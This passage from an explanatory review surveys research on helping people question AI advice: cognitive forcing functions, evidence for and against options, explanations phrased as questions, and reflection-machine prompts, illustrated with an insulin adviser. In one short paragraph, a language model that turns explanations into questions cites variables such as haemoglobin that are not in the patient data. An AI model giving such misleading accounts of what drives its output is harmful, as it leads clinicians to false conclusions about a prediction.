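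They illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was 73 per cent accurate on two tasks. At identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI by itself. By the formula above, if people caught half of the AI's errors on the reviews, they must have rejected about 24 per cent of its correct verdicts, more than the 18.5 per cent at which they would have matched the AI's accuracy.

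The 2024 review found no significant difference between AI that explained its advice and AI that didn't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering generative AI, found that explanations were associated with larger gains for people with AI over people alone. AI agents collected its 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. As in the 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone in the 171 results that allowed this comparison (*g* = −0.35).

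That association is weak evidence that explanations make people better at questioning advice. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because the experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. Comparing people who use an AI with people working alone also can't show whether an explanation led users to question the advice or persuaded them to follow it. If the AI performs better than its users, an explanation that simply persuades them to follow it will increase their gain over working alone.

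As systems become more accurate than their users, general scepticism about their advice leads to more errors. A less accurate person can still improve on a system if the two make different mistakes, as Bansal and colleagues note. Such differences most likely arise when the person has information that the system lacks. A patient who knows that the insulin adviser does not take meal size into account has a specific reason to question its advice before an unusually large meal, even if its advice is usually better than their own judgement. None of these experiments tested whether people who know what a system leaves out use that knowledge to decide when to question its advice.

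Users will also have fewer chances to discover a system's weaknesses for themselves. If a patient gets advice at three meals a day, a system that is right 99 times in 100 will give wrong advice about once a month, and the patient may not recognise the error.

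## Questions and prompts that make users examine advice

Designers can also try to help users notice errors by changing how users receive advice, without telling them more about the system. Some designs delay the advice, some present evidence on both sides, and others ask the user questions. Most of the experiments that introduced these designs ran between 2021 and 2024 and used simulated or narrow systems. Their results are useful for comparing the designs, but they don't show how people treat current assistants.

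### Delaying the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgement so that the person thinks the decision through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice because they suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence and act on that.

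In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In the three forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds for it.

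| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did worse when the advice was right, which offset most of the gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 67 per cent of the time with forcing, compared with 72 per cent without.

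Participants needed to know almost nothing about the AI to catch its errors. It erred when it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a photograph. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph. A 30-second wait would help a user of the insulin adviser only if they could form their own view of the dose in that time.

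### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that systems should help people evaluate their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and defending it. The user considers several options, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation has to make decisions at a large scale.

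Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using weights of evidence. In its basic form, the weight that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ].

Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with a condition have a symptom, and 20 per cent of patients without the condition also have it. The symptom's weight is log 3, or about 1.1, which counts in favour of the condition. A test result found in 10 per cent of patients with the condition and 40 per cent of the others has a weight of about −1.4. If the two findings are independent both in patients with the condition and in those without it, their weights add up to about −0.3, slightly against the condition.

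In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations. In an earlier study of doctors, described by Fischer (2024) in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, evidence for and against did not make decisions more accurate, though the doctors liked being prompted to reflect.

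This design requires more system understanding than a delay does. Users need to know where the evidence comes from and what it leaves out, because weights calculated from other people's cases may not fit their own. For the insulin adviser, the design would at least show users when rules conflict, such as when heat is listed as a reason for a higher dose and alcohol as a reason for a lower one.

### Explanations phrased as questions

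An explanation can be turned into a question with little rewriting. For example, "You need more insulin because it is 29 °C" becomes "If it is 29 °C, does it follow that you need more insulin?" Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this kind of change with 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. Participants judged more accurately whether statements were logically valid when the AI's explanations were phrased as questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, notes that questions did better than both causal explanations and no feedback.

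To answer such a question, a user needs knowledge of the subject and some care with logic, but no knowledge of the system, so the design suits people new to the system. However, the answer does not show how the system reached its advice.

### Reflection machines

In *Reflection Machines* (2023), Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues proposed adding a second program to a medical decision-support system. The first program recommends a treatment, and the second would question the doctor's decision to accept or reject it. It would base its questions on the weakest evidence for the doctor's choice, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation, such as the result of a test nobody has done.

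Their example is a 40-year-old man with lasting back pain. Walking made the pain spread to both legs, and rest relieved the leg pain. A Dutch decision tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which did not cure the pain. A physiotherapist then thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and an operation relieved his symptoms. A reflection machine might have presented the surgeon with a question about the leg pain at the start.

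Haselager and colleagues chose the case knowing how it ended, and they had not tested such a machine. They also warn that the machine could become another black box. A doctor could answer a question about leg pain from medical knowledge, but to judge how much the missing scan mattered, the doctor would need to know what information the decision tool had used.

### A taxonomy of questions

The proposal did not specify which questions a machine should ask. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types. It bases them on Socratic questioning, a teaching method that uses questions to expose assumptions and test reasons, and combines a classification of Socratic questions written for teachers and students with Liao and colleagues' question bank.

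The question bank matches users' questions to explanation methods that can answer them. Fischer and colleagues did the reverse and turned the information in an explanation into a question for the user. For example, "Factor x was decisive" becomes "Is it relevant to focus on factor x?" If two explanation methods rank the factors differently, the question can be which factor matters more. A counterfactual can become a question about whether the patient could make the change.

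The table applies the ten types to a patient whose insulin adviser has recommended a higher dose at 29 °C, under the rules of the first experiment. The questions are invented examples.

| Type | Question for the patient | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | Will you be outdoors in this heat, or in a cool office? | Diabetes and own plans |
| Relevance of data | Is it relevant to focus on temperature today? | Diabetes |
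| Dataset | Which things that affect your blood glucose does the adviser leave out? | Diabetes and the system |
| Causal structure | Does it follow from the heat that you need more insulin? | Diabetes |
| Alternatives | Would your usual dose be better? | Diabetes |
| Own assumptions | What dose did you expect before you saw the advice, and why? | Diabetes |
| Preferences | Are you more worried about a high reading or a low one? | Diabetes and own priorities |
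| Consequences | What could happen if you take more insulin and then go for a run? | Diabetes |
| Possible changes | How much cooler would a room have to be to remove the adviser's reason for a higher dose? | The system |
| Model behaviour | Would the adviser give the same advice at 25 °C if nothing else changed? | The system |

A patient could answer seven of these questions without knowing how the adviser works, but the other three require system understanding. The seven might prevent a wrong dose, but they test knowledge of diabetes and of the patient's own circumstances.

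Questions about model behaviour are most useful near a threshold. Fischer and colleagues suggest reconsidering a recommendation if the system treats people aged 50 and over differently and the patient is 48. The faulty adviser in the second insulin experiment made its errors at or slightly below its own thresholds for heat, exercise and tension, so questions asked near those thresholds could cover every error. But a patient who didn't know the correct temperature threshold was 26 °C might still accept wrong advice at 29 °C.

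Fischer and colleagues discussed the taxonomy with an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedics researcher and three education researchers, who expected it to be useful. The study did not test whether the questions affect decisions. Fischer and colleagues think developers and regulators should assess a system's performance, and they do not want questions to make users responsible for it.

### What clinicians thought of the questions

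*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same team, describes a prototype that displayed five questions beside treatment predictions for back pain. One was whether a 47-year-old patient's age mattered, since it was close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted success of surgery from 23 to 46 per cent. Six spine specialists looked at the prototype and gave their opinions in interviews.

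The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much, because they already considered the important factors and thought others, such as age, mattered less. They thought questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or to teach novices how the system works. Novices could learn, for example, that the system counts previous operations but ignores how long ago they took place, even though an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter.

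The same paper describes using a language model to turn explanations into questions. A few of the questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A doctor who doesn't know which variables the system uses could conclude from such a question that haemoglobin had affected the prediction.

### Prompts in AI assistants

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations" in office work. These are short critiques shown beside an AI's suggestions. The 24 participants used an AI to make shortlists, a task like choosing job applicants to interview, and the AI suggested criteria for ranking the options. In half of the conditions, each criterion came with a critique of up to two sentences that pointed out a risk, bias, limitation or alternative.

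The critiques could lead people to think critically about the task and their own thinking. How people experienced them depended on the task's urgency and importance, their own expertise and responsibility, and whether they could act on the critique. Drosos and colleagues mainly wanted to understand this experience, and they acknowledge that the effect of provocations is difficult to quantify. To judge a critique of a ranking criterion, users need to know their own goals, but not how the AI produced it. A language model also writes the critiques, so users have to examine those too.

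For *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to move to another country. Each person wrote down their thoughts, then talked to one of two assistants that asked questions but gave no advice. One assistant tracked which kinds of consideration the person had neglected and asked about them. Of its users, 72 per cent agreed that its questions helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent for the other assistant. About three-quarters of each group said the questions had helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

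This trial shows that people can find a series of questions helpful, but the participants had no AI advice to examine, and the researchers did not follow up on the participants' decisions. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) bears more directly on reliance. It compares an assistant that becomes available once the user has worked on the task with one that becomes available after a similar delay, regardless of what the user does. This comparison can separate the effect of thinking from that of waiting, which Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second delay could not. *AI Watchdog* also notes that forcing functions have mostly been shown to work in single decisions, and its researchers knew of no earlier test of them against manipulation in longer conversations.

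### Effort, dislike and rejected good advice

Answering questions takes effort, and a review of more than 100 studies, described in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, found that people usually avoid mental effort. If an adviser is almost always right, nearly all the questions a patient answers will be about correct advice, and many patients would probably start clicking through them without thinking.

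Fischer and colleagues reply in the taxonomy paper that reflection always takes some effort, though designers have to balance it against the benefit. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision. In the experiment with beer reviews, prompting users only on the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident would have missed just one of its errors.

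People also react differently. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who received deliberately unfinished AI output, some found the extra work "liberating" and others only a burden. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, but they liked it less than the ordinary designs. Other participants benefited less but did not mind forcing more than the ordinary designs, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit them. Fischer proposes adapting the questions instead, to ask novices more about cause and effect and give experienced doctors more support for independent judgement.

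Users who dislike these questions and prompts may switch to a product that interrupts them less. Some participants in the trial by Tarvirdians and colleagues complained that they had expected advice but the assistant only asked questions. A company could let users choose between questions and advice, but the users who most need the questions might turn them off.

Questions can also make people reject good advice. This happened to a small extent in the experiments by Le and colleagues, and probably in the meal experiment too. A question needs to make people more selective about which advice they accept, unless wrong advice is especially harmful. A question that only expresses doubt may not do this. Microsoft's guidance for product designers, *AI-framed questioning*, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

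### Measuring whether people think

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a question made someone think. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger want to measure cognitive engagement, the mental work people put into understanding and evaluating a decision. Researchers can record brain activity or pupil size, but both methods require expertise and equipment.

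Fischer and Schraffenberger therefore drafted questionnaire items, many adapted from education and healthcare. Users would rate, for example, whether the system helped them compare options, recognise their own assumptions or understand its limitations. Nobody has yet validated the scale, and it could be as poor a guide as the self-ratings in the first insulin experiment. Fischer and Schraffenberger also recognise that an overconfident person may score highly on items about confidence without having examined anything.

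### Whether questioning builds system understanding

People seem to learn more from advice when they have to examine it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which users retained knowledge only if they had actively considered the AI's recommendations. But this knowledge may be about the subject rather than the system.

Questions about a system's behaviour are more likely to build system understanding. A doctor who often sees questions about patients close to 50 will learn that the system has a threshold there. A patient who has to predict the advice at 25 °C, and then sees the answer, practises the skill that van der Waa and colleagues tested. The six spine specialists supported this idea when they suggested that questions could teach novices how a system works, but this was only their opinion, and they were not novices.

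An experiment could settle the matter by giving one group explanations as statements and another group the same explanations as questions. Both groups would then predict the system's advice in new situations and decide whether to follow it. Researchers would need both tests because, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, asking people to predict an AI's output is itself a strong way to make them pay attention, so explanations may look more effective in prediction tests than they are in ordinary use.
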